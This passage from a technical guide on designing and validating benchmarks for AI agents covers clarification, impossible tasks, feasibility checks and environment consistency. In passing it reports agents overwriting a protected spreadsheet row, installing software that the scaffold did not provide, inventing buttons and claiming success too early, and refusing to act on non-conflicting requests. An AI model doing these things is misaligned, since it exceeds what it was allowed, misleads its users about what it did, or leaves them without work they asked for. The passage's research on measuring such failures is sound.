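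Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested both conditions. They removed information from clear tasks in TheAgentCompany and two other benchmarks, and sorted what they removed into four kinds:

- the *goal*, or what the agent must produce
- a *constraint*, such as what counts as a "top" customer
- an *input*, such as which file to use
- the *context*, such as which team should receive a report.

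Agents then attempted each altered task. A gap was classed as outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the final states varied, and benign if the agents reliably worked out the missing detail. Testing gaps this way seems more reliable than asking a model whether a sentence sounds ambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of 100 altered tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, at least once in three attempts. This rose to 78% when it could question a simulated user. It had solved the original versions of all these tasks, but only because the researchers had selected tasks that it and two other models could solve.

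Benchmarks that let agents ask questions should report the number of questions as well as success, because asking more may help only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, compared with 186 under the ordinary prompt, but its gain from asking rose only from 23.3 to 25.6 points. A benchmark that reports only success would favour the prompt that led to more questions, though many users would not.

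The final state may not show whether an agent asked the user for clarification. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents see images from the user's point of view and must choose the item on a website that the user means. The paper reviewed 64 successful attempts by three models, Terra, Gemini and Doubao, on tasks meant to require clarification. In 55 of them, the agent guessed while at least two items were still plausible. Only three successes followed a useful answer from the user. A benchmark that claims to test clarification therefore has to check the conversation as well as the result.

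Failures to ask also differ in seriousness. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies the clarity of instructions for maintaining software systems while keeping the environment and the safe action the same. Its scoring separates acting on the wrong target from doing more than the user authorised. When the agent takes no action, the scoring distinguishes a request for clarification from a refusal, a deferral or an empty reply. These distinctions would be useful in enterprise benchmarks, where changing the wrong customer's record is much worse than stopping.

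*OSWorld 2.0* uses its simulated user for tasks where the environment lacks necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and should answer only from facts written for that task. In a visa task, the agent fills in an application for a student who has asked it to make sure there are no problems before submitting. The programme costs $18,000, but the student's bank certificate shows $12,000. In one run, the agent completed nine questionnaires, stopped before signing, explained the shortfall and asked for a new certificate. When the certificate arrived, the agent noticed suspicious details in the file and asked again. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application.

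People checked the simulated user's replies at 20 points in each of 20 tasks and found all of them reasonable. Limiting what the simulated user knows also keeps benchmark tasks from becoming too easy. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested a simulated user that could see why the checker had marked an attempt as failed, and it sometimes told the agent exactly which system setting to change. This was useful for studying ambiguity, but few real users could give such an answer.

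*OSWorld 2.0* labels only six of its 108 tasks as tests of whether an agent asks when it should. These make good case studies but are too few to rank models on this ability.

### Task length

Most original OSWorld tasks take fewer than ten actions, and Epoch AI notes that only about 12% take more than 20. Short tasks are easier to write and check, and a failure usually has one cause. But they don't show whether an agent can keep track of a job that takes several hours.

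Length alone is a poor goal when designing a task. One of OSWorld's longest tasks takes 104 steps, but it mostly repeats the work of marking multiple-choice exam papers and entering the results in a spreadsheet. *OSWorld 2.0* required the difficulty to come from steps that depend on one another. In its expense task, for example, the account codes are in a policy document, the amounts are in emails and confirmed by bank records, and the employee number is in an old report.

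Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair mistakes, it will finish a 30-step task 74% of the time (0.99³⁰) and a 300-step task 5% of the time. Real agents can repair some mistakes, but the pattern is similar. In experiments from mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of *OSWorld 2.0* tasks while earning a partial score of 54.8%. None of the models in the comparison completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

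A long task is therefore a strong test of whether an agent can do a whole job but a weak test of any single skill within it. For example, an agent may fail a video-editing task before it reaches the video. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore classifies trajectories by whether the agent handled the intended difficulty, failed because of it, or never really faced it. For measuring one skill, short tasks that begin just before the agent needs it will usually work better.

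The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for agents. Of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that people could do in under 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy. One booking task has a pop-up that keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without much thought, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

### Permitted tools

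When a task can be done in several ways, models choose differently. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, programming interfaces or direct changes to files in 78% of tasks, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. Working this way can be efficient, but it can also break things that the program's graphical interface would have protected. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases.

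A benchmark meant to measure whether an agent gets office work done should allow scripts and use the checker to catch any damage. If it is meant to measure whether the agent can operate screens, authors have to block the other routes. Leaving code execution out of the scaffold may not be enough. Epoch AI saw models without a code tool download Python packages anyway. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, installed two packages for handling data and spreadsheets. Authors also need to remove the terminal and any means of installing software, and tell the agent about the restriction so that it doesn't waste steps.

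Authors can also run the same tasks under both sets of rules, as the team behind ERP-Bench did.

### Tasks that are meant to be impossible

About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because they require something the program does not support. A benchmark without such tasks does not penalize an agent for always trying to complete the task, even though doing so can be expensive or harmful in real use. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that faced unachievable goals and invented buttons, filled in the wrong fields, skipped the impossible step or reported success too early.

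The agent earns credit on these tasks only if it outputs FAIL. Running out of steps does not count, because the final state may look the same whether the agent recognised the problem or got lost.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, found a way to produce impossible tasks automatically. They ran three models on ordinary tasks and recorded the tools that each successful attempt used. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools used by the three models, the critical tools are those in all three sets:

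C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

The researchers then removed the tools in C. If three agents buy a product by different routes but all call the payment function, removing that function should make the purchase impossible. This procedure produced 1,036 impossible tasks from an initial 2,327, some of which came from τ-bench. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that just over 94% were impossible. Even when three models all used a tool, another route may exist without it, so benchmark authors still need to verify each task.

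Cheng and colleagues instructed every model to first judge whether the task was feasible and to answer STOP if a required tool was missing. They measured the *false continue rate*, the share of impossible tasks on which the agent carried on. This rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Agents without this instruction would probably do worse.

An agent that always stops has a perfect false continue rate of zero, and one that answers FAIL to every task scores about 8% on OSWorld. Authors should therefore report results on impossible tasks separately, along with the share of feasible tasks that the agent wrongly abandons. They could also require the agent to explain why it stopped, since failing to find a menu doesn't establish that the feature is missing.

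### Rewriting a vague instruction

Suppose a benchmark simulates a company with an accounting program and a team chat, and a task author writes, "Send the team our top customers." The author wants to test whether an agent can find figures in business software and deliver them to colleagues, but the task as written mostly tests whether the agent can guess what the author meant. The four kinds of missing information that Pu and colleagues describe are a convenient checklist for finding what such a task leaves out.

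1. **Goal.** The instruction does not say what to produce. "Send the team a list of our top five customers' names, best first."
2. **Constraint.** "Top" and "best" could refer to revenue, profit or number of orders, over any period. "Send the team the names of the five customers with the highest total of paid invoices dated in 2025, highest first." The words "dated in" matter, because a customer may pay a December invoice in January.
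3. **Input.** The company also has an old sales spreadsheet with slightly different totals. The author adds: "Use the invoices in the accounting program."
4. **Context.** "The team" could be any of several groups, and the agent could use chat or email. The author replaces "Send the team" with "Post in the #sales channel".

The finished instruction is "Using the invoices in the accounting program, find the five customers with the highest total of paid invoices dated in 2025. Post their names in the #sales channel, highest total first."

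The instruction doesn't mention which report to open or how to filter it, because finding that out is part of the ability being tested. The author should give the instruction to two colleagues who have not seen the checker. If they post different lists, the wording still needs revising.

The author can also make a version that tests whether the agent asks for missing information. This version should replace "dated in 2025" with "dated in the year we agreed on". The simulated user should know the year, but no file or message should reveal it. The checker should then require both the right list and a question about the year. Deleting "dated in 2025" without replacing it would be a mistake, because the agent could reasonably total the invoices from all years. Pu and colleagues treat such cases as new tasks and screen them out.

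To create an impossible version of the task, the author could ask the agent to schedule the post for Monday morning in a chat program that has no scheduling feature. The agent earns credit if it reports that the program cannot schedule posts. It fails if it posts the list immediately and says the job is done.

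## Showing that each task can be completed

A task can be impossible to complete even if its instruction is clear. The setup script may have failed to copy a file, the agent's account may lack a permission, or the step limit may be too low. A task is *feasible* if an agent can complete it from its instruction, in its environment, and with the tools and limits that the benchmark allows.

### Kinds of evidence

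Benchmark authors mostly rely on four kinds of evidence, which support quite different claims.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The author completes the task. | The environment contains a route to the goal. | Whether anyone without the author's knowledge would find it |
| Other people complete it after seeing only the instruction. | The instruction and environment contain enough information for a person. | Whether an agent could do the same with its own tools and limits |
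| A reference solver completes it. | A scripted route works, and the checker accepts the result. | Whether an agent has access to everything the script uses |
| An agent completes it. | An agent can find a solution with those tools and limits. | Whether the success was genuine |

A task can have a solution that an agent could not find. Suppose the task is to change a company's invoice template, but no menu links to the settings page. An agent would have to guess the page's address. The task's author, who knows the address and types it in, is unlikely to notice that the link is missing.

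A successful agent attempt tests the instruction, the environment and the limits together, but someone still has to read the trajectory to confirm that the agent did what was asked. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, with a checker that examines only the points along the way. An agent could pass with a driving route, and its success would be no evidence that the task as written can be completed.

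Selecting for difficulty can also remove the tasks with the best evidence of feasibility, which are those an agent has already completed. Kerboua and colleagues ran an agent on each draft task for WebArena-Pro and discarded the tasks it solved on its first attempt. A second annotator then confirmed on the live application that each remaining task was feasible. This annotator also finalised the scoring criteria, so the check differed from an attempt by someone who had seen only the instruction. The two best agents later completed about 187 of the 300 tasks each, which shows that many of the tasks are feasible. For any task that no agent has completed, the evidence of feasibility is still the annotator's check.

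An overall human success rate cannot replace checking each task. People completed about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks, but that rate alone is no evidence that the other 28% were feasible.

### How the OSWorld 2.0 team checked its tasks

Each *OSWorld 2.0* task went through three rounds of checks after its author had built it:

1. A coding agent wrote unit tests, which are small programs that run the scoring rules on expected solutions.
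2. Two independent annotators each completed the task from start to finish. They checked whether the instruction and environment were sufficient, whether the scoring rules matched the intended outcome, and whether the checkpoints covered the main work with balanced weights.
3. Several frontier agents attempted the task. Their trajectories exposed remaining gaps in the scoring rules and solutions that the author had not expected.

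Whenever a disagreement arose, the team revised the task or its scoring rules. The team removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous.

The human attempts are the best evidence here that the tasks can be completed, but they were time-consuming. Half of the 108 tasks take a skilled person about 1.6 hours or longer, so two attempts at each of those alone would take more than 170 hours. The procedure would be even more convincing if the annotators worked only from the instruction and saw the scoring rules afterwards, but the paper does not specify the order.

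The description also gives no count of tasks revised or removed, so readers can't tell how many faults each round caught. If the two annotators found most of the infeasible tasks, other teams should probably copy that step first, but if the agents found many more, two human attempts are not enough.

Experience with the first OSWorld suggests that careful checking still leaves many faults. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the 2024 release. Outside organisations later reported about 300 issues. Many involved changed websites, vague wording or overly strict checkers, so the figure does not show how many tasks were infeasible.

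Human attempts also may not reveal that a task is impossible for some agents. Six *OSWorld 2.0* tasks have screens that change while the agent is deciding what to do. The paper describes some tasks of this kind, such as the booking task with the moving pop-up, as "structurally impossible" for agents that work from separate screenshots. People can complete that task, but perhaps the agents in the experiment could not. Benchmark authors can reasonably keep such tasks to expose this weakness, but they should report the results separately.

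### WorkArena's scripted solvers

For WorkArena, Drouin and colleagues relied on automation instead, writing a reference solver by hand for each of the 33 tasks with Playwright, a library that lets programs control a browser. To filter a list of incidents, for example, a user has to open a hidden menu, add up to five conditions, fill them in and press "Run". The tasks have 19,912 instances with different names, values or products, so the solvers can't replay one fixed recording.

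The solvers show that each task is feasible, provide correct examples for agents to learn from, and make it easier to find tasks that a ServiceNow update has broken.

*WorkArena++* builds longer solvers from shorter ones. Setting up a new employee, for instance, combines opening the right page, creating a user account, opening the catalogue, ordering a laptop and assigning it to that user. The checkers are combined in a similar way. This saves a lot of work and means that even a long task can have a solver.

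Because these solvers work through the browser, a successful run is good evidence that the necessary pages and controls work and that the checker accepts the result, but only for the instance that the solver ran on. Drouin and colleagues measured the solvers' length on ten random instances per task, while many tasks have 1,000. Running a script on every instance takes little effort and would catch a product that is missing from the catalogue in only one instance.

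The solvers provide much weaker evidence about reading and understanding. On questions about a single chart, the solver takes exactly one action, which must be the reply because the agent has to send an answer. Its success therefore doesn't show that an agent can read the chart. The knowledge-base solver always takes four actions, although an agent may have to open several articles to find the answer.

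Drouin and colleagues partly filled this gap in another way. GPT-4 wrote the knowledge-base articles and the questions about them, and GPT-3.5 then tried to answer each question from its article. When it failed, GPT-4 rewrote the question. Using a second model guarded against ambiguous questions that GPT-4 answered correctly anyway. This check showed that the articles contained the answers, but not that an agent could find the right article among 100. GPT-4o's eight successes in ten attempts are better evidence that an agent could.

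Combined solvers can hide the same kind of gap. In the harder version of an expense task from *WorkArena++*, the agent has to learn from a company article that it should delete duplicate expenses and keep one of each. A script with this rule built in would still pass if the article were missing.

Solvers are particularly useful after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found that changes in outside software, services or web pages had caused problems in 12 of them. Cheaper language models that reviewed the tasks often disagreed about which ones had this problem, with agreement of only 0.21 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the team relied on rerunning the reference solutions. Rerunning them reveals changes that stop the solver or the checker from working, but it can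 miss a redesign that hides a button only from agents.

### Solvers with privileged access

A reference solver can pass a task that no agent could complete. Suppose the task is to add a supplier to a purchasing system. The solver writes a new row directly to the database, the checker finds the row, and the test passes. But the form on the screen requires a tax number that appears nowhere in the instruction or the environment, so an agent that uses the form cannot save the supplier. The solver's pass shows only that the checker recognises a correct row.

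The script's author also has a subtler advantage in knowing the names of page elements. The author can look up a button's name in the page's code and use it in the script to click the button. The agent may see only an unlabelled icon, or its text outline of the page may leave the button out.

WorkArena's agents could have had this problem even though the solvers used the browser. The scaffold cut off the end of a page's outline when it was too long for the model. The whole prompt could contain 40,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for GPT-4o but only 8,000 for Llama 3. Playwright could always reach a button near the end of a long page, but the button could be visible to GPT-4o and missing for Llama 3, so the same task could be feasible for one agent and not the other.

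To avoid most of these problems, authors should give the solver the same account, starting state and actions as the agent. The solver should also get any facts it needs from pages or files that the agent can open. Such a solver is harder to write and breaks more often when the interface changes, but agents would often run into the same failures. A script that writes to the database is still a quick way to test the checker.

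### Step, time and memory limits

Drouin and colleagues allowed their agents 15 steps, and the final agents took one action per step. The solver needs more than 15 actions on average in nine of the 33 tasks, including about 47 to create a hardware record.

The nine tasks may still have been feasible, because the solvers may take unnecessary actions. GPT-4o's results on forms suggest that they sometimes do. It succeeded in 20 of its 50 attempts at form tasks (40%). Only one of the five form tasks has a solver that averages 15 actions or fewer, and that task can account for at most ten of the successes. At least ten must therefore have come from the other four, whose solvers average 18 to 47 actions, though some of these may have been unusually short instances. The number of actions a solver takes is an upper limit on how many are necessary. When it exceeds the agent's limit, the benchmark's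 author should raise the agent's limit or demonstrate a shorter route.

Time and memory limits can cause the same problem. Of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks in which Buchanan and colleagues found defects, about eight had problems with the environment or its resource limits. The original authors had based the limits on their own use, and some were too tight. The repaired version has a *feasibility floor*, which requires the reference solution and the checker to run reliably within limits that are at least 1.5 times what they need. If they need 10 minutes and 4 GB of memory, the task must allow at least 15 minutes and 6 GB.

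This is a sensible minimum, but an agent has to read, explore and correct its mistakes, whereas a script follows steps fixed in advance. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired benchmark timed out. When the team allowed up to 32 times as long, few attempts timed out except those by the small models, and most of the remaining failures had other causes.

Rerunning failed attempts with a much higher limit is therefore a useful test. If the agent then succeeds, the task is feasible, and the original limit made the benchmark a test of speed as well as ability. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 scored about 14% at limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, so the step limit probably wasn't the reason for its low score.

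### What failed attempts show

One genuine success proves that a task is feasible for that agent, but even many failures prove little. Suppose an agent has probability p of succeeding in each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is compatible with ten failures at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

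(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

An agent that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 26%. After three failures, the upper limit is 63%. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring the limit below 5%.

A success rate of zero does not show that a task is impossible, because it describes only the agent tested. WorkArena has six list-filtering tasks, and four agents attempted each one ten times. All 240 attempts failed, although the tasks have working solvers and Drouin and colleagues describe them as fairly simple for people. Drouin and colleagues attribute the failures to an unusual page element. The 15-step limit may also have contributed, since the solvers for five of the six tasks average 16 to 20 actions, but agents did no better on the sixth, whose solver averages about 13.

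Failures are more informative when the task ought to be easy. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting tasks with surprising results, because consistent failure on easy tasks may mean that they are impossible. A simple calculation shows how much the expected difficulty matters. Assume that one task in ten is broken and that agents succeed in a share r of attempts at comparable working tasks. After ten independent failures, the chance that the task is broken is:

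0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − r)¹⁰)

| Usual success rate on comparable tasks | Chance that the task is broken after ten failures |
|---|---|
| 70% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 2% | 12% |

Real attempts are less independent than this, because ten runs of the same model share the same weaknesses. Ten failures by very different agents would be stronger evidence that a task can't be completed. In practice, failed attempts are useful for deciding which tasks a person should inspect first, much more so on easy benchmarks than on hard ones.

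### Claiming that a task is impossible

Labeling a task as deliberately impossible is harder to justify than labeling it feasible. One working solution shows that a task is feasible, but an impossible task must have no solution, including any that the author never considered.

XLANG Lab found that some of the original OSWorld labels were wrong. The team had marked a request to customise the background in VS Code, a code editor, as infeasible because the built-in options were insufficient, but models could do it with an extension. Other tasks were impossible in the expected application but feasible with a second one. For example, an agent can't download an image inside the image editor GIMP, but can easily do so with a browser. The instructions didn't always make clear that the agent had to stay in the expected application.

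Wrongly labelling a task impossible penalises an agent that solves it and rewards one that gives up. OSWorld has 30 impossible tasks among its 369, so each wrong label can change the overall score by only about 0.3 percentage points, but the score on the impossible tasks by 3.3 points. The larger change matters if someone uses that score to judge whether an agent stops when it should.

The OSWorld team added restrictions to some instructions, such as "using only GIMP's built-in features". These restrictions make it much easier to check that a task is impossible, because the task writer only has to examine one version of one program. They also make the request a little artificial, since most people who want an image don't care which program downloads it. When an extension or another program is a reasonable solution, it seems better to relabel the task as feasible and write a new checker.

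Proving that a task is impossible is easiest in a closed environment. If an agent can act only through a fixed list of functions, and one is removed, as Cheng and colleagues did, someone can read the code to confirm that no other route remains. On a desktop with internet access, an agent can install software or write its own, so nobody can list every possible route.

*WorkArena++* has 104 infeasible tasks, made from 52 workflows, each with two versions of the instructions. One kind requires filling in a form field that doesn't exist. In some tasks the agent also has to justify its decision, for example by naming the missing field. The form is good evidence that the field is missing, but on a configurable platform the author should also check that the agent's account can't add the field.

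For other tasks labelled impossible, the author should name the missing feature and the software version, then try to complete the task with extensions, other programs, configuration files and the command line. It also helps to have several strong agents look for a route, without giving them the option to stop, because one success disproves the label. Authors should repeat the agent test as agents improve, since models have already found routes that four rounds of human checking missed.

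### A feasibility record for one task

A successful attempt shows only that the task can be completed in the version of the task and environment used for that attempt. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore identifies each release by the versions of its task data, website code, benchmark code and virtual machine, and records which versions each run used. Authors can record the same information for their feasibility checks.

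The invented record below is for the task rewritten in the previous section, in which the agent posts in the #sales channel the names of the top five customers by paid invoices for 2025. The benchmark initially allowed 40 steps. A step is a click, a typed entry, a scroll or a key press, for both people and agents.

| Who attempted it | Information available | Environment and account | Steps | Result |
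|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Instruction, reference answer and checker code | Release 1.0, administrator | 18 | Passed |
| Person A | Instruction only | Release 1.0, agent's account | 33 | Found the customers but could not post in #sales |
| Person B | Instruction only | Release 1.1, agent's account | 44 | Passed |
| Person C | Instruction only | Release 1.1, agent's account | 37 | Passed |
| Reference solver | Dates and channel name from the instruction, and totals from the invoice pages | Release 1.1, agent's account | 26 | Passed after each of five resets |
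| Agent using screenshots | Instruction only | Release 1.1, agent's account | 52 | Passed, and a person confirmed from the trajectory that it used the invoices |

The author missed the permission problem because administrators can post in every channel. After Person A found it, the team added the agent's account to #sales and issued release 1.1. Person A already knew the answer, so the team recruited two new people.

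Person B's attempt took 44 steps, which also showed that the limit of 40 was too low. The team multiplied 44 by 1.5 and rounded up to set a new limit of 70. Basing the limit on the solver would have given 39 steps, too few for Person B or the agent.

The solver ran five times because the setup of a starting state can fail intermittently, and a single successful run would not rule this out. In one OSWorld task, the setup software pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor could end up in the wrong place.

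A real record would also name the agent's model and scaffold, and mark the agent's attempt as a validation run so that nobody counts it towards a published score. The entry for this task can then read "Feasible from the instruction alone in release 1.1, using screenshots and the agent's account, within 70 steps." If the team upgrades the accounting program, it should rerun the solver and have someone check that the screens still show what an agent needs. If the team replaces screenshots with a text outline, it needs a new agent attempt.

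## Checking that the environment is consistent

Even after people have shown that a task can be completed, the next agent may face a slightly different version of it. A reset may leave an old file behind, or two programs may show different amounts for the same order. An environment can be consistent in at least four senses, and each needs its own test.

| What must agree | How to test it | Example of a fault |
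|---|---|---|
| Records in different applications | Choose people, orders and amounts that appear in several applications, read each one everywhere it appears, and compare the values. | A customer has one email address in the sales system and another at the support desk. |
| The instruction, data, reference answer and checker of one task | Run the checker on the untouched starting state, which should fail, and again after the reference solver, which should pass. Then have someone read all four parts side by side. | The instruction allows delivery by Friday, but the checker requires Thursday. |
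| The starting states of separate attempts | Reset the environment many times and compare the files, database and screen just before the agent would begin. | A file from the previous attempt is still on the desktop. |
| Responses to the same action | Restore one state several times, send the same action each time, and compare the replies and the resulting states. | The same search finds an employee once and misses them the next time. |

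A new record may get a different ID or timestamp in each attempt. The comparisons should ignore such differences unless the task depends on them.

### Records in different applications

If a team fills each application separately, someone has to find every mismatch between them. Gruenbaum and colleagues avoid this in the Era by Eon benchmark by generating a whole fictional company at once. An author chooses an industry, a company size, a business model, a set of applications and a seed, which is a number that fixes every random choice. The generator then builds an *entity graph*, a single network of the company's employees, customers, deals, support tickets and calls. It creates each record after the ones it depends on, so every ticket comes from a contact at an existing customer.

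Each simulated product rebuilds this graph from the same seed and keeps only the records that the real product would hold. For example, a sales call appears in Gong, a call-recording service, with its participants and transcript, and in Salesforce, a customer database, as an activity attached to the same contact. The simulators never send data to one another, so transfer errors cannot occur. An automated test regenerates the benchmark's stored companies and confirms that every byte is unchanged.

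The company also has internal databases, such as an analytics warehouse. A language model designs the tables once, and ordinary code fills them. The code copies any name, date or amount already in the graph and invents only facts specific to that database. A final check looks up every shared identifier in the graph and compares every copied value with its source. If an identifier is missing or a value differs, the generator rejects the database. The generator deliberately adds some mess, such as inconsistent capitals and placeholder text, but never to the shared identifiers and values.

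The generator computes each answer from the finished records, so the answer includes any rows that match the question by coincidence. But the agent may not be able to find a correct answer with the tools it has. An early question linked recorded calls to customer contacts through an internal identifier. This worked on the stored data, but the call service shows its own participant numbers instead, and only the email address is visible in both systems. An audit that reads every fact back through the agent's tools caught the problem and now rejects such questions. The team also drops a question for any company whose data allows two right answers, such as a tie for the largest account.

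A simulated company's data can be consistent and still look artificial. A detector flagged 55.2% of the records from the first version of the generator for signs of artificial data, such as customers called Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3. After five rounds of revision, the detector flagged none.

### How the parts of one task drift apart

The instruction, data, reference answer and checker often come from different people or get edited at different times. Rana and Ivanov use the term *artifact drift* for what follows, when the four parts describe slightly different versions of the same task. Their method, Anchor, generates all four from one specification:

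1. A practitioner describes a business process, including its records, decisions, rules and goal.
2. An engineer turns the description into a constraint program, which lists the quantities to decide and the rules they must satisfy.
3. Software picks stock levels, prices, deadlines and other details. A solver called CP-SAT either finds a solution and proves that no better one exists, or rejects the combination.
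4. Code turns each solved case into an instruction, a set of starting records, a script that enters the solution, and a checker.

One of the easier tasks in ERP-Bench shows why this helps. Four customers have ordered 32 office privacy panels, due in six to eight days, and the warehouse has 27. The panels sell for $442.85 each, and the company must keep a margin of at least 28.7% on any it buys in. There are four ways to buy more:

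| Delivery option | Days | Minimum order | Price per panel | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 3 | 3 | $380.63 | 14.0% |
| Priority | 6 | 11 | $278.72 | 37.1% |
| Scheduled freight | 12 | 9 | $253.30 | 42.8% |
| Bulk container | 18 | 18 | $143.53 | 67.6% |

Only the priority option arrives in time with enough margin, so the reference solution buys 11 panels even though the company is only five short. If someone changed the priority delivery time to nine days in the database alone, the instruction would still make sense, but the task would be impossible because no supplier could satisfy both rules. In Anchor, the change would go into the specification, and the solver would reject the task.

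Impossible combinations are common. The software discarded 732 tasks, more than two-thirds of those it tried, to get 300. A few of the discarded tasks may have been solvable, because the software also discards a task when the solver runs out of time.

Rana and Ivanov then ran four checks on the 300 finished tasks. An agent that did nothing scored zero on every task, and the reference solution got full marks on every task. A language model compared the parts of each task and reported mismatches. Finally, they looked for any attempt that obeyed every rule and still beat the solver's best solution, which would reveal a mistake in the specification or a gap in the checker. They found none in 16,159 attempts.

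These results are reassuring about the code that generates the parts, but much less so about the specification. If the engineer forgot a business rule, it will be missing from the instruction, the reference solution and the checker, and all four checks can still pass. The roughly 20 hours that practitioners spent reviewing early tasks are a better safeguard against such omissions. Measuring how much drift Anchor prevents would require a comparison with similar tasks whose parts were written separately.

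Generating everything from one source doesn't rule out small translation errors either. In the panel task, the instruction gives one customer's budget as $1,922, while the checker uses $1,921.97, so an order for exactly $1,922 would satisfy the instruction but exceed the checker's limit. The discrepancy does no harm here, because the customer's four panels cost $1,771.40 at the required list price, but the same rounding could matter in a task with a tighter budget. Fixing the generator would correct every affected task at once, though a new mistake introduced there could spread just as widely.

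In the experiments, agents satisfied every rule in 25.9% of attempts and also found the best solution in 17.4%. Attempts that satisfied every rule averaged 93.4 out of 100 for decision quality, so agents lost most of their marks by breaking rules, such as delivery deadlines, and few by overspending. This conclusion depends on the specification being correct, because an agent that breaks a mistaken rule gets the same score as one that makes a real mistake.

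### Acceptance checks before any agent runs

Consistency matters even more when the agent has to find its own tasks, because it can mistake an accidental contradiction for work that needs doing. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoBuddy-Bench, where an agent searches an employee's mail, chats, calendar and files for outstanding requests and then carries them out.

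The generator keeps the simulated company's history in a dated graph, so it can work out what was true on any day. Code calculates the correct outcome of each task from those facts and the company's rules. In one example, a research lab has finished three training runs and allows comparisons only between runs that used the same data. Run B has the best result but used more data, so the correct decision is to promote Run A. The generator must also link every document mentioned in a task to one exact revision and the figures behind it. If any link fails, it rejects the whole build.

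Before any agent starts, an automatic acceptance check confirms that:

- there are enough tasks and they cover every type
- every task has a required output
- every request states the details that its correct outcome depends on, such as the recipients or the document to update.

The check on requests is particularly useful because it can catch a reference answer that includes a recipient nobody mentioned. But none of these checks compares one task with another, and the company used in the experiments passed them all even though it contained pairs of requests that confused the agents.

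One employee received two requests from the same colleague on the same day. By email, the colleague asked the employee to send every unsent invoice with a balance of at least 1,500, regardless of due date. By chat, the colleague asked the employee to send the unsent invoices that were past due. GPT-6 Luna treated these as conflicting rules, asked which one applied, sent nothing and scored zero on both tasks.

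The requests don't strictly contradict each other, because the employee could send every invoice that meets either condition. But agents stopped to ask or reported that they were blocked in 28.9% of attempts at business-system tasks, and Chen and colleagues say that pairs like this were often the reason. Starting the second message with "Separately from my email" would probably have removed much of the confusion. If they wanted to test whether agents can tell separate requests from conflicting ones, they should report the tasks with such pairs separately.

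### Starting every attempt from the same state

A reset has to restore everything that affects the task, including the cursor's position. In the OSWorld task from the previous section, the agent has to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor's location. To move the cursor to line 9, the setup software presses the down key eight times in less than a tenth of a second.

If some or all of the inputs that move the cursor came too early, the cursor could stay on line 1 or stop at line 4. An agent that then puts the picture at the cursor has done what the user asked, but a checker that looks for the picture on line 9 reports a failure.

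Such faults are hard to find because they appear or disappear depending on how fast the machine runs. XLANG Lab saw the word processor take a minute to open on newly started cloud machines, which were still loading their disk images. Other faults came from outside the machine. Google Drive, which held the tasks' files, sometimes blocked all downloads when too many people were using the files.

The team moved the files to another host, halved the size of the disk image, installed missing fonts, and made the setup software wait until a document had opened. It also adjusted the delays between setup actions for different types of machine. Adjusting delays is the least reliable of these fixes, because a delay that is long enough on one machine may be too short on a busier one. Checking the result is safer. In this case, the setup software could read the cursor's line number before the agent starts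 and repeat the setup if it isn't 9.

Gruenbaum and colleagues start every run with a fresh copy of the simulated company, and their software reads back the records in each simulator before asking any questions. If the records are wrong, it marks that simulator's questions as "not asked", so a setup fault never counts as an agent's failure.

An earlier task can also spoil the starting state of a later one. AutoBuddy-Bench runs all of an employee's tasks for one day in sequence on the same workspace. If two tasks involve the same account, completing one can change the records that determine the right outcome of the other. Chen and colleagues exclude an affected task if the agent attempts it and fails, but keep it if the agent passes, which biases scores upwards. The effect is small because each run excluded at most seven of the 120 tasks. With seven exclusions, a score of 0.70 would have been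 between 0.66 and 0.72 if every task had counted.

Restoring the workspace after each task would solve this, but changes would no longer accumulate as they do over a real working day. An author who wants to keep the sequence could calculate each task's correct outcome from the records as the previous task left them.

### Responses to the same action

A repeatable environment can be written as a function:

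(s′, o) = f(s, a)

If an agent takes the same action in the same state, the environment should always move to the same new state and show the agent the same thing. A language model that simulates the environment can easily break this rule.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, used language models in this way for 382 tasks from 100 kinds of professional work, such as emergency triage and customs processing, because few of these fields have a public test environment. Gemini 3 Flash played the environment in the main experiments. The team then ran eight agents again with Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-5.2 in that role. Four of the agents show how much the scores changed:

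| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as environment | Qwen 3.5 Plus as environment | GPT-5.2 as environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Average of all eight | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

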